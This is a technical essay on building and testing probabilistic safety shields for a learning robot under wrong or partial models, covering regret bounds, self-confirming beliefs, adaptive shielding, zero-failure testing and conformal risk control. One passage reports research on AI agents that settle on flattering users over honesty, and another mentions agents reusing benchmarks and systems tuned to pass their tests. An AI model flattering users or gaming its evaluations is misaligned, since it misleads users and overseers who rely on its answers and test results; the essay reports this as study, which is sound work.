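The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, without needing that prior. But it had high regret in safe worlds, with a median of 39.6. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, so this median means that the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

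This is weaker evidence about wrong models than the paper suggests. Both agents had the safe and the risky worlds among their hypotheses, so the Bayesian agent failed because it gave the true world too little weight. It also failed only under an extreme prior. With these payoffs, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm has the higher reward will avoid that arm if it gives a risky world a probability above 4%. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent handles only small problems without states and that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

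### Which problems a computer can solve

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary Euclidean space, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Their original bound on its regret over T rounds was T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to about √T, which is the best possible growth rate.

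Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the natural shape when each trip ends in one of several distinct ways. It also happens if the arms form a general polytope or if the equations become slightly more complicated. In another example, finding the best arm is easy for someone who knows the true hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

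These results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't prevent an engineer from handling a problem with two actions and three outcomes. With a short list of arms, she can use Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses arms at random, favouring those that have given high rewards. But Exp3 never stops trying any arm, so the robot would still climb the wet ramp now and then.

Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm, the one with the T^(2/3) bound, is also unsuitable for a shield. It keeps a set of average outcomes that it treats as possible. The set starts very small and grows only when results fall outside it. If the set contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner pulls that arm to find out more. This optimism is efficient when mistakes do little harm, but a shield has to start with a large set of possible dangers and rule them out only on good evidence.

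### Low regret still allows falls

On the original ramp, climbing earns 0.5 on average, more than the 0.4 benchmark set by the claim of at most 0.8. A robot that climbs on every wet trip therefore has negative regret against that claim, even though it falls on half of those trips.

Increasing the penalty for a fall relative to a detour helps only partly. Suppose a detour earns 0.99 instead of 0.4, so that a fall loses 100 times as much reward as a detour. In the harder variant, each climb adds 0.69 to the regret. A learner whose regret is √T, ignoring constants, has a regret of 100 over 10,000 wet trips, so it could still climb about 145 times and fall about 100 times. Its average regret per trip tends to zero as the number of trips grows, but the number of falls can keep rising.

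Many regret bounds also assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Appel and Kosoy's bound for robust MDPs covers separate episodes, so the agent starts over after each one. If a mistake is permanent, low regret may be impossible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a state with no reward forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. No algorithm does well in both, because the agent can learn which environment it is in only by taking an action that may lose it all future reward.

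Credal sets don't solve this problem. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the treatment of such traps a big open question that infra-Bayesianism doesn't address. In the trapped bandit, which shows a milder form of the problem, even the cautious agent had a catastrophe in 4% of runs, because it had to pull both arms to find out which one gave more reward.

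### Turning a partial claim into a shield

The engineer can avoid these problems by fixing the claim before the robot starts. The shield then blocks any action for which the credal set allows a fall probability above the threshold. If the claim is true, it provides upper coverage, and the shield's decision is sound regardless of delays, people or batteries. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks every wet trip if the claim is only that the fall probability is at most 0.8. To let the robot climb, she needs a much stronger claim that is also true, such as a fall probability of at most 0.03 on a ramp covered with grit.

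If the learner is to choose among claims while the robot operates, the unsafe event needs its own limit, separate from the reward. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give an algorithm that keeps expected costs within their limits in every episode with high probability. It needs a starting policy that meets the limits with some margin. When the cost of a new policy is uncertain, the algorithm uses the safe policy with probability

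(w − c)/(w − b),

where w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost, c is the limit and b is an upper bound on the safe policy's cost.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 expected falls per wet trip and the detour never leads to a fall. With w = 0.8, the robot takes the detour with probability 0.9375 and climbs with probability 0.0625, which keeps expected falls within the limit. The limit holds only on average over the random choice, so a shield that limits the risk of each action would still forbid the climb.

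Zuo and Stradi assume that the transition probabilities and the distribution of costs stay fixed, and they estimate w from data. A true credal claim could supply w without that assumption, but they would still need the safe policy. An earlier algorithm that wasn't given one broke the limits while searching for it.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) adds safety constraints to learning against an adversary that influences the next state. Its bound guarantees that violations become rarer over time but doesn't exclude them at the start, when a shield is most needed.

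An agent without a safe policy can hand control to an advisor who has one. In Kosoy's 2019 paper, the advisor takes only safe actions and has at least a small chance of taking the best one. Ignoring constants, an agent that plans about 10,000 steps ahead would hand over control about ten times and lose about 1,000 steps' worth of reward. The theorem requires a finite list of environments that includes the true one. The agent discards environments that become improbable, so it has the same weakness as a shield that drops Model B.

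*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also seek reward. It assumes that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to what to do in similar states, and doesn't require a list of world models.

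That assumption suits the M-open case better, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent has to compare more features. If six numbers describe each state, regret can grow as T^(13/14), or about 370,000 over a million steps, again ignoring constants. The assumption fails if rain and detergent look the same to the robot, because the mentor's advice about one would mislead it about the other.

### When every credal set is false

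Suppose worn tyres raise the probability of a fall on wet trips to 0.9. The claim that it is at most 0.8 is then false, and if every other hypothesis is also false, Appel and Kosoy's theorem gives no guarantee. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes ambiguity, where the true distribution is in a set but nobody knows which member it is, from misspecification, where it is outside the set. Credal sets handle ambiguity, but they make misspecification less likely without ruling it out.

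The engineer can always ensure that one hypothesis is true by adding the claim that anything may happen. But that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward, and a shield that relied on it would block everything. A less extreme remedy is to widen each credal set by a fixed distance, which makes a nearly correct hypothesis true. Appel and Kosoy do this to handle infinite lists of hypotheses, but they know how large the gaps between neighbouring hypotheses are, whereas the engineer doesn't know how far her claims are from the truth.

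*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) takes a more gradual approach for a decision-maker who fears that none of her models is correct. She also considers distributions outside her set, but with a penalty that grows with their distance from it. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a claim that falls have a probability of at most q gives the risk score

λ · ln(1 − q + q · e^(1/λ)).

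For the gritted ramp, q is 0.03. The score is about 0.04 with λ = 2, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the trip. With λ = 0.5 the score is about 0.09, and the shield blocks it.

Unlike the regret theorem, this rule still gives a bound when the claim is false. The true risk exceeds the score by at most λ times the KL divergence between the real distribution and the nearest one in the set. If the real fall probability on the gritted ramp is 0.10, that divergence is about 0.053, and with λ = 2 the bound on the true risk is about 0.14. The engineer can't calculate this bound, because finding the divergence requires the real fall probability, and she can't determine from the data which λ to use.

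## Learning from data that the shield itself selects

The engineer made her first 200 trips with the shield off and a crash mat beside the ramp, so only the weather determined how many wet trips she recorded. Once she switches the shield on, it affects that number too. If it blocks the wet ramp, all her new data come from dry trips, where Model A is the better model. Most theorems about posterior probabilities and stacking assume a fixed source of data, so they don't cover weights that affect which data are collected next.

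### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

Economists have studied this problem in people and firms that learn from the results of their own decisions. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, asked where a Bayesian learner ends up if none of its models is correct. If its behaviour settles down, its posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest weighted divergence

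K(m, θ) = Σ m(s, a) · KL( Q(· | s, a) ‖ Q_θ(· | s, a) ),

where Q is the true transition function, Q_θ is the one in model θ, and m(s, a) is the share of steps on which the learner is in state s and takes action a. An action that the learner never takes has a share of zero, so a model can be badly wrong about it and still fit the data best.

A policy and its shares m form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief about the models that meets three conditions:

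- The policy is optimal under the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to models with the smallest K(m, θ).
- The policy produces the shares m in the real environment.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that at least one such equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and some technical conditions hold. A learner whose behaviour settles down reaches one of these equilibria if it gives little weight to the distant future or believes it has nothing left to learn.

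Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016), which covers problems in which the state does not change, gives the example of a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, for average revenue of 68 or 20, so she should always charge 2. She believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. Matching her actual average sales at both prices would require a = 42 and b = 4, which she has ruled out.

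| Prices charged | Best-fitting model | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | a = 40, b = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | any with a − 10b = 2 | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| 2 on 35 days out of 36 | a = 40, b = 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If she always charges 2, then 10 is the better price under the model that best fits her data, and if she always charges 10, then 2 is the better price under every best-fitting model. The only equilibrium is the mixture in the last row, where she expects the same revenue from both prices and is wrong about both. More data won't help her, because her prices keep producing data that support this belief.

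*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) computes such equilibria with linear programs. A designer could use a similar method to look for bad steady states before deployment, but only for true processes she can write down.

### A shield that opens and closes

Suppose the engineer now refits her stacking weights every month, using only that month's 1,000 scheduled trips. The ramp is wet on ten of them, and the shield's threshold is 0.05. In an average year, the first four months look like this.

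| Month | Shield on the wet ramp | Wet trips made | Falls | Model B's new weight | New estimate of wet-ramp risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 10 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| 2 | blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | permits | 10 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| 4 | blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

In month 2 the shield blocks every wet trip, so the record contains nothing that favours Model B. In month 3 Model B's weight therefore falls to zero, the estimated risk returns to 0.01, and the shield lets the robot onto a ramp where it falls half the time. Over a year the robot falls about 30 times, compared with 60 without a shield and 5 if the engineer had stopped refitting after the first month. The real sequence is less regular because the delays vary randomly. After about one blocked month in seven, Model B keeps enough weight by chance for the shield to stay closed, but in the long run the shield is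 still open about half the time.

Posterior probabilities do even worse here, because Model A has the better total score whether or not the record includes wet trips, so the shield opens and stays open. At the site where 10% of trips are wet, using the posterior makes the shield alternate between open and closed, even if the engineer never discards a trip. Model B gains about 0.083 in log score per trip while the shield is open, and Model A gains about 0.078 per scheduled trip while it is closed. The averaged risk therefore keeps drifting back to the threshold from both sides. Like the monopolist, the shield never settles on one action, and it ends up permitting about 49% of wet trips.

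Medical risk scores have the same problem. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied scores that doctors use to decide whom to treat, and that analysts then refit to the outcomes of the treated patients. In their simplest example, a high estimated risk of influenza leads to widespread vaccination, infections fall, and the next risk estimate is so low that vaccination seems unnecessary.

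They proved that repeated refitting can make the score either converge or swing permanently between two values. It swings if, near the balance point, a small rise in the score lowers the next measured risk by at least as much. Their proof assumes that doctors respond smoothly to the score. A shield responds far more abruptly, since raising the estimate from 0.049 to 0.051 stops every wet trip, so one would expect swings.

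### Caution that nobody tests

A shield that overestimates risk can stay wrong forever. On the gritted ramp, where the true risk of a fall is only 0.001, a shield that gives Model B all the weight on wet trips blocks every wet trip, so no new data can correct it. If the shield underestimates the risk, falls will eventually reveal the error, at least when the weights for wet trips depend only on wet trips.

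In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a person never invests because she believes that investing more would not raise her income. Since she never invests, her belief "cannot be disconfirmed". They also define a stricter kind of equilibrium that must survive small amounts of experimentation, and the equilibrium in which she never invests does not. But on the wet ramp, experimenting would mean taking the action that the shield exists to prevent.

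*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents that can answer honestly or flatter the user. An agent that would settle on honesty with a correct model can settle on flattery with a misspecified one, even where honesty earns more.

Even a correct model is not always enough. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, consider a learner that knows the outcome is α + βx plus noise, where x is its own action, but must estimate α and β. For example, x could be a robot's speed and the outcome the distance it skids. As the estimates settle, the robot drives at almost the same speed on every trip. It then learns how far it skids at that speed, but very little about other speeds.

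Each trip makes the estimate of β more precise roughly in proportion to the squared difference between the new speed and the average past speed. Small changes in belief therefore produce small changes in speed, which add even less information. The learner fails to find the true values in almost every case if its action depends smoothly on its belief and responds to changes in the estimate of β that data at the current speed cannot detect. A controller that always aims for the same predicted skid distance does not respond to such changes, and Kaji and colleagues find that complete learning can be likely under rules of this kind. A shield that only blocks or permits actions does not depend smoothly on belief, so the theorem applies more directly to the robot's speed controller than to its shield.

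### Learning the model and the shield together

Astrid Brorholt and four colleagues tested both kinds of error in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It counts transitions as it trains, and every 1,000 episodes the program re-estimates the model and computes a new shield. They compared three estimators:

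- MAP gives a single smoothed estimate of each probability.
- PAC gives intervals that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence.
- LUI starts with wide intervals and narrows them faster than PAC, but without that guarantee.

By default, the researchers used a robust LUI shield, which uses the worst values in the intervals, with a risk threshold of 0.05 over 100 steps. They ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments. In most of them, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. Agents without a shield generally had more violations, despite a large penalty for each one.

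The difference was greatest in two environments. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at every step. In the other, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. After training, the unshielded agent's policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes on the roads and 99.2% near the well. With the default shield, these figures were 0% and about 4%, but the agent also earned much less reward.

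The researchers also found that a robust shield can't distinguish actions shown to be risky from actions with too little data to judge, and blocks both. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose at random from all actions. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two environments, the agent never found the better routes.

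Caution didn't always make the agent safer, either. In an aircraft environment, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often. This narrowed the route's intervals and made it look safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. Frequent updates made this worse, with a figure of 12.9% when the shield was replaced every 250 episodes and 7.0% when it was replaced every 2,000. Near the gravity well the pattern was reversed, so the paper offers no general rule for how often to update.

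Exploration outside the shield is reasonable in a simulator, but on the ramp it causes real falls. If the robot chose at random between climbing and the detour on 5% of wet trips, it would climb on 2.5% of all wet trips. With 120 wet trips a year, it would climb three times a year and fall once or twice. On the gritted ramp, the seven safe climbs needed to retire Model B would take more than two years.

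### Expanding the safe zone from inside

Yang and colleagues' method, safe equilibrium exploration, avoids unsafe experiments by collecting data only inside the zone that is safe under the agent's current model. The agent uses these data to improve the model and expand the zone. Exploration stops when the zone can't grow without a better model and the model can't improve without a larger zone. The final zone may not include everything that is actually safe.

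How far the zone grows depends on an assumed limit on how quickly the environment's behaviour can change between similar states and actions. In a test with a simple moving object, the true limit was 1.73. Given this value, the method found all of the truly safe zone in eight rounds. It still succeeded with 1.90, but with 2.00 it stopped after two rounds, having found about 1% of the zone. Starting with too little knowledge had a similar effect. On a pendulum, the method found about 52% of the safe zone with its default settings.

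An assumed limit that is too high therefore leads to the overcautious trap. Yang and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the limit until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. This is risky when the true value is unknown, because a zone can also look reasonably large when the limit is too low to be safe. The method also assumes that each action has exactly one possible result in each state, which is not true of a ramp where the robot falls half the time.

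### What the engineer can do

Keeping old data is the simplest remedy, but it assumes that the ramp has not changed, and it fails if one set of weights covers all trips. With stacking on the full record, dry trips dilute the ten wet trips from the first month. The shield opens again once fewer than about one recorded trip in 350 is wet, and in the long run it is open for a little more than one month in four. If wet trips have separate weights, dry trips can't dilute them, and the shield stays closed.

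She can instead freeze the weights wherever the shield blocks an action and keep updating them elsewhere. This assumes that the frozen weights were good enough when the blocking began. Freezing preserves upper coverage if the weighted forecast already had it, but it also preserves any needless caution.

A third option is to let the robot climb the ramp on some wet trips, chosen at random, and give those climbs more weight. If it climbs on one wet trip in 20, she counts each climb 20 times, which on average restores the record that an unshielded robot would have produced. She needs to know the probability of each climb, and it can't be zero, so this doesn't work with a shield that blocks every wet climb. If an operator instead picks trips when the ramp looks less slippery, the record is biased again unless it includes what the operator saw.

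The results are also noisy because one wet trip in 20 gives only six climbs a year. Liley and colleagues discuss hold-out sets, a related remedy for risk scores. Even perfect reweighting removes only the bias caused by the shield's choices, so on the original ramp, posterior probabilities would still favour Model A.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes its samples from a simulator, which removes the shield's influence on the data. But the engineer would have to assume that her simulator has the right probability of a fall on the wet ramp, and she doesn't know that probability. If the simulator sets it at 0.01, as Model A does, a million simulated trips will give an estimate close to 0.01 even if the real probability is different.

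For this ramp, the best choice is probably to keep separate weights for wet trips, freeze them while the shield blocks, and put the crash mat back for a month whenever someone changes the surface. A month with the mat gives her about ten real climbs, enough to drop Model B if the grit works. She has to assume that the mat prevents damage, that it doesn't affect how the robot drives, and that someone tells her when the surface changes.

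## Testing the shielded agent without trusting any model

Once the crash mat is back beside the ramp, the engineer can also test the robot and its shield as a single machine. She freezes both so that neither learns during the test, sends the robot on n ordinary trips, and counts the falls. The count supports a guarantee about how often the robot falls that holds even if every model inside the shield is wrong.

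### A limit from a clean record

Suppose each trip ends in a fall with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trips without a fall is then (1 − p)^n. If the record is clean, the engineer can reject every p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value she can't reject is the 95% upper limit U:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the formula to misread documents and finds that an error-rate limit of 0.001 requires 2,995 cases without an error. A limit of one in a million requires about three million such cases.

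This applies the Clopper–Pearson method, used earlier for single transitions, to whole trips. On the greasy ramp, where the separate intervals missed the true risk of 8.1%, 36 whole trips would have a 95% chance of including at least one fall, even if the engineer never found out about the grease.

If the robot falls k times, the upper limit on p is the value at which the chance of k or fewer falls is 5%.

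| Falls in n trips | 95% upper limit | Trips needed for a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,290 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 7,750 |

### Stopping whenever one likes

These limits assume that the engineer chose n in advance. Suppose she instead plans 2,995 trips, extends the test to 4,740 if there is a fall, then to 6,290 if there is a second, and so on down the table. A robot with a true fall rate just above 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing the first check, but about an 11% chance of passing one of the first four.

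A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it as a series of ranges, one for each sample size, that have at least a 95% probability of all containing the true value. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to validity at any stopping time, including one chosen by looking at the data.

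*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) divides the 5% error among all sample sizes in proportion to 1/n². Applying the same division to the zero-failure formula leaves an error of only about three billionths for n = 3,000. The limit after 3,000 clean trips is then 0.0065, more than six times the ordinary limit.

In a more efficient test, the engineer starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the fall rate is 0.001 or more, sizing her bets as if the rate were 0.0002. Each clean trip multiplies her money by 0.9998/0.999, and each fall divides it by five. If the claim is true, her money can't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. She can reject the claim as soon as she does. Reaching £20 takes 3,743 clean trips, plus about 2,010 more for each fall. If she bet on a rate of exactly zero, she would need only 2,995 clean trips,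 but she would lose all her money at the first fall.

### From the test to the customer

The limit carries over to the customer's site only if the trips there resemble the test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that, for software, each test case must be as likely in the test as in real operation. If the trips differ, but no kind of trip is more than ten times as common at the new site as in the test, the fall rate there is at most ten times as high, so a limit of 0.001 becomes 0.01. The test trips must also be independent. Trips made in one dry week share the same weather, so even 3,000 of them give little evidence about falls in the rain.

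The system must not change either. If the engineer repairs the shield after a fall, she should start the count again with new trips, because her earlier clean trips tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini warn in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents that revise themselves while reusing the same benchmark, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have tuned a system to pass its test.

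*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) gives a procedure for updating a shield. The procedure uses one set of runs to enlarge the region in which the shield operates and a separate set to certify the result. The new shield replaces the old one only if it passes certification.

The engineer also has to detect the unsafe events. If the camera catches only half the falls, the limit after a clean record is 6/n instead of 3/n.

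### Random trips and wet trips

If the shield relies on Model A and permits wet trips, the robot falls on 0.5% of all trips. A test of 2,995 trips would contain about 15 falls and expose the problem. But at a drier site, where the ramp is wet on one trip in 10,000, the same test has an 86% chance of finding no falls. The resulting upper bound of 0.001 on the fall rate is correct, since the real rate is 0.00005, but the robot still has a 50% chance of falling the next time it climbs in the rain.

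Dividing a limit on the overall rate by how often a situation occurs gives a limit for that situation. Where 1% of trips are wet, a clean test limits the risk on a wet trip to 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. At the drier site the same division gives 10, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1.

The tester can get a useful limit on the risk of a fall sooner by hosing down the ramp. After 59 wet trips without a fall, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per wet trip is 0.05. If she waited for rain instead, she would need about 5,900 trips to get 59 wet ones at the site where 1% of trips are wet. If the true risk per wet trip is 0.5, she can expect a fall by about the second trip with the ramp hosed down, compared with about the 200th without hosing.

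Her limit applies only to ramps wetted with a hose, and detergent may be more dangerous. She still needs thousands of dry trips to limit the overall rate, because a small risk on 99% of trips can outweigh a larger one on the rest. If she wants 95% confidence that the wet and dry limits both hold, she can allow each a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the limit for a clean record of n trips from 3/n to 3.7/n.

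### Setting the threshold from test data

Test data can also set the shield's threshold, through a method called conformal risk control. *CORA* (2026) uses it for agents that operate phone apps. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold τ. For n recorded cases with known outcomes, let H(τ) be the number of harmful actions that the guard would have let through. The method picks the largest τ for which

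(H(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the next case, which might be harmful. If the next case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, the chance that it is harmful and gets through is at most α.

The scores need not be accurate. Model A gives a fall a probability of 0 on dry trips and 0.01 on wet ones. Suppose 1,000 unshielded trips include five falls, all on the wet ramp. With α = 0.001, the method must block all five, so it sets τ just below 0.01, and the shield blocks every wet trip. Model A's estimate for wet trips is 50 times too low, but it ranks them above dry ones, which is all the method needs here. But with α = 0.01, the left side is only 6/1,001 even with no shield, so the method lets the robot climb in the rain.

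*CORA* describes α = 0.01 as a promise that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the guard blocks half the proposals, up to 2% of the actions it lets through could be harmful.

The guarantee is also weaker than a 95% limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it averages over the calibration data as well as the new case. Some records therefore lead to a threshold that is too loose, and stricter thresholds from other records make up for them. This is partly why α = 0.001 can work with 999 recorded cases, while the zero-failure limit needs 2,995.

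Loosening the threshold must also never reduce the harm in any individual case. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. The condition holds for a single decision about whether to climb, but it can fail over several steps, because a strict shield might stop the robot halfway along a ledge where standing still is dangerous. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists a further assumption, that the most cautious setting always meets the target, which may also fail on the ledge.

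*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) drops the first condition if there are many calibration cases relative to the number of thresholds compared. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires the chosen threshold to be stable when the data change slightly. Adaptive conformal inference goes further and keeps adjusting the threshold during operation.

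### A billion hours without a failure

Very low failure rates take too long to confirm by testing. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

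They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives much the same answer. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t₀ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. A stronger conclusion has to come from prior belief. To end up with a median survival time of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer essentially has to believe in that figure beforehand.

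Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive. In one set of test data from a command and control system, a 3.6-fold rise in the estimated mean time to failure took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but that it is then uncertain whether the simulator and the program that recognises failures can be trusted. For the engineer, this brings back the original problem of a wrong model. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. They reject the common reading that their 1993 paper set a fixed numerical limit.

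### Driving

The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. To have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the US rate, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove such cars safe by test-driving them before release.

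Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence on serious injuries, partly because the difference is far larger than 20%, but most of it could be collected only after release. Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a statistical test of deaths alone.

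The figures also combine many software versions, so they describe the fleet's history better than its latest release. The totals for individual cities provide less evidence. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but its 8.6 million miles there give a 95% upper limit of 0.35 per million, above the human benchmark of 0.22. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road-safety institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes overall in about 50 million miles, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cities also have little snow, so the record provides little evidence about driving in it.

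### Generating the difficult cases

If random tests seldom reach dangerous situations, a program can generate them. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) train an agent, run it 1,000 times and mark each run as safe or unsafe. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses images of the states into short lists of numbers and can turn such lists back into images. The method draws a strict and a lenient boundary around the compressed states that seem safe. It generates new states between the two boundaries, finds starting positions likely to lead there and continues training the agent from those positions.

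| Simulated task | Bounds on violation rate before | After targeted training | After ordinary extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 0.11–0.41 | 0.09–0.18 | 0.20–0.45 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.21–0.48 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.21–0.43 |

The stated confidence is 99.9%. The comparison is good evidence that the generated scenarios help training, but the bounds themselves are doubtful. If there are no violations and the boundary has one parameter, the formula for the bounds gives a limit of zero. But the theorem from which Prashant and Easwaran derive the formula gives about 0.007 for 1,000 runs, which agrees with the zero-failure bound. A plain count would also be a simpler way to bound the overall violation rate. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 independent runs give a range at most about 0.10 wide, much narrower than either range before the targeted training.

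The guarantee assumes that runs in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled runs. Generated scenarios change that distribution by design, so the final count needs to use starting positions sampled as they would occur in deployment.

### Using wrong models to choose the tests

A model can be useful for choosing tests even if nobody trusts its probabilities. Model B is wrong about delays, but it predicts falls on the wet ramp, which is a good reason to test there. If it had been wrong about falls too, the engineer would only have wasted some test trips.

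She can estimate the overall fall rate from tests chosen this way if she knows how often each situation occurs. Suppose she runs 100 wet and 100 dry trips with a shield that permits both, and the robot falls on 50 of the wet trips and none of the dry ones. Her estimate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0, or 0.5%. The 0.01 is the frequency of wet conditions, which she takes from weather records. The calculation doesn't use either model's probability of a fall.

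*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) presents a method for industrial processes that actively searches for the boundary between safe and unsafe operation, then uses separate calibration data to limit how often it approves an unsafe policy. That limit applies on average over policies like those in the calibration set, so it is little use to an engineer with a single robot. She can still search first, using Model B to find weaknesses before she starts the count that supports her promise.

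A search guided by models can miss dangers that none of them contains. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes ways to measure how much of the space of possible disturbances a set of tests has covered, but someone has to define that space first. If nobody has thought of detergent, the tests can cover the whole space and still miss it. Random trips at the customer's site include detergent as often as it really occurs there, so the engineer should reserve part of her testing budget for them.

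## Correcting the shield while it runs

If someone spills detergent on the ramp a month after the shield passes its test, the ramp will be more slippery than it was during the test. The robot can detect such a change with its own sensors. Ten times a second, it predicts its position a tenth of a second ahead and then measures where it actually is. If the gap between the predicted and measured positions grows, the shield can become more cautious without waiting for a new test.

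### An error rate that holds for any data

Suppose the robot draws a circle around each predicted position and counts a miss whenever its real position is outside. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave a rule that keeps the share of misses close to a target α. The radius comes from past errors. At a working level α_t of 0.2, for example, it is the radius that would have covered 80% of them. After each step the rule adjusts the level:

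α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the next circle. Each hit raises the level by 0.01, which lets the circle shrink a little.

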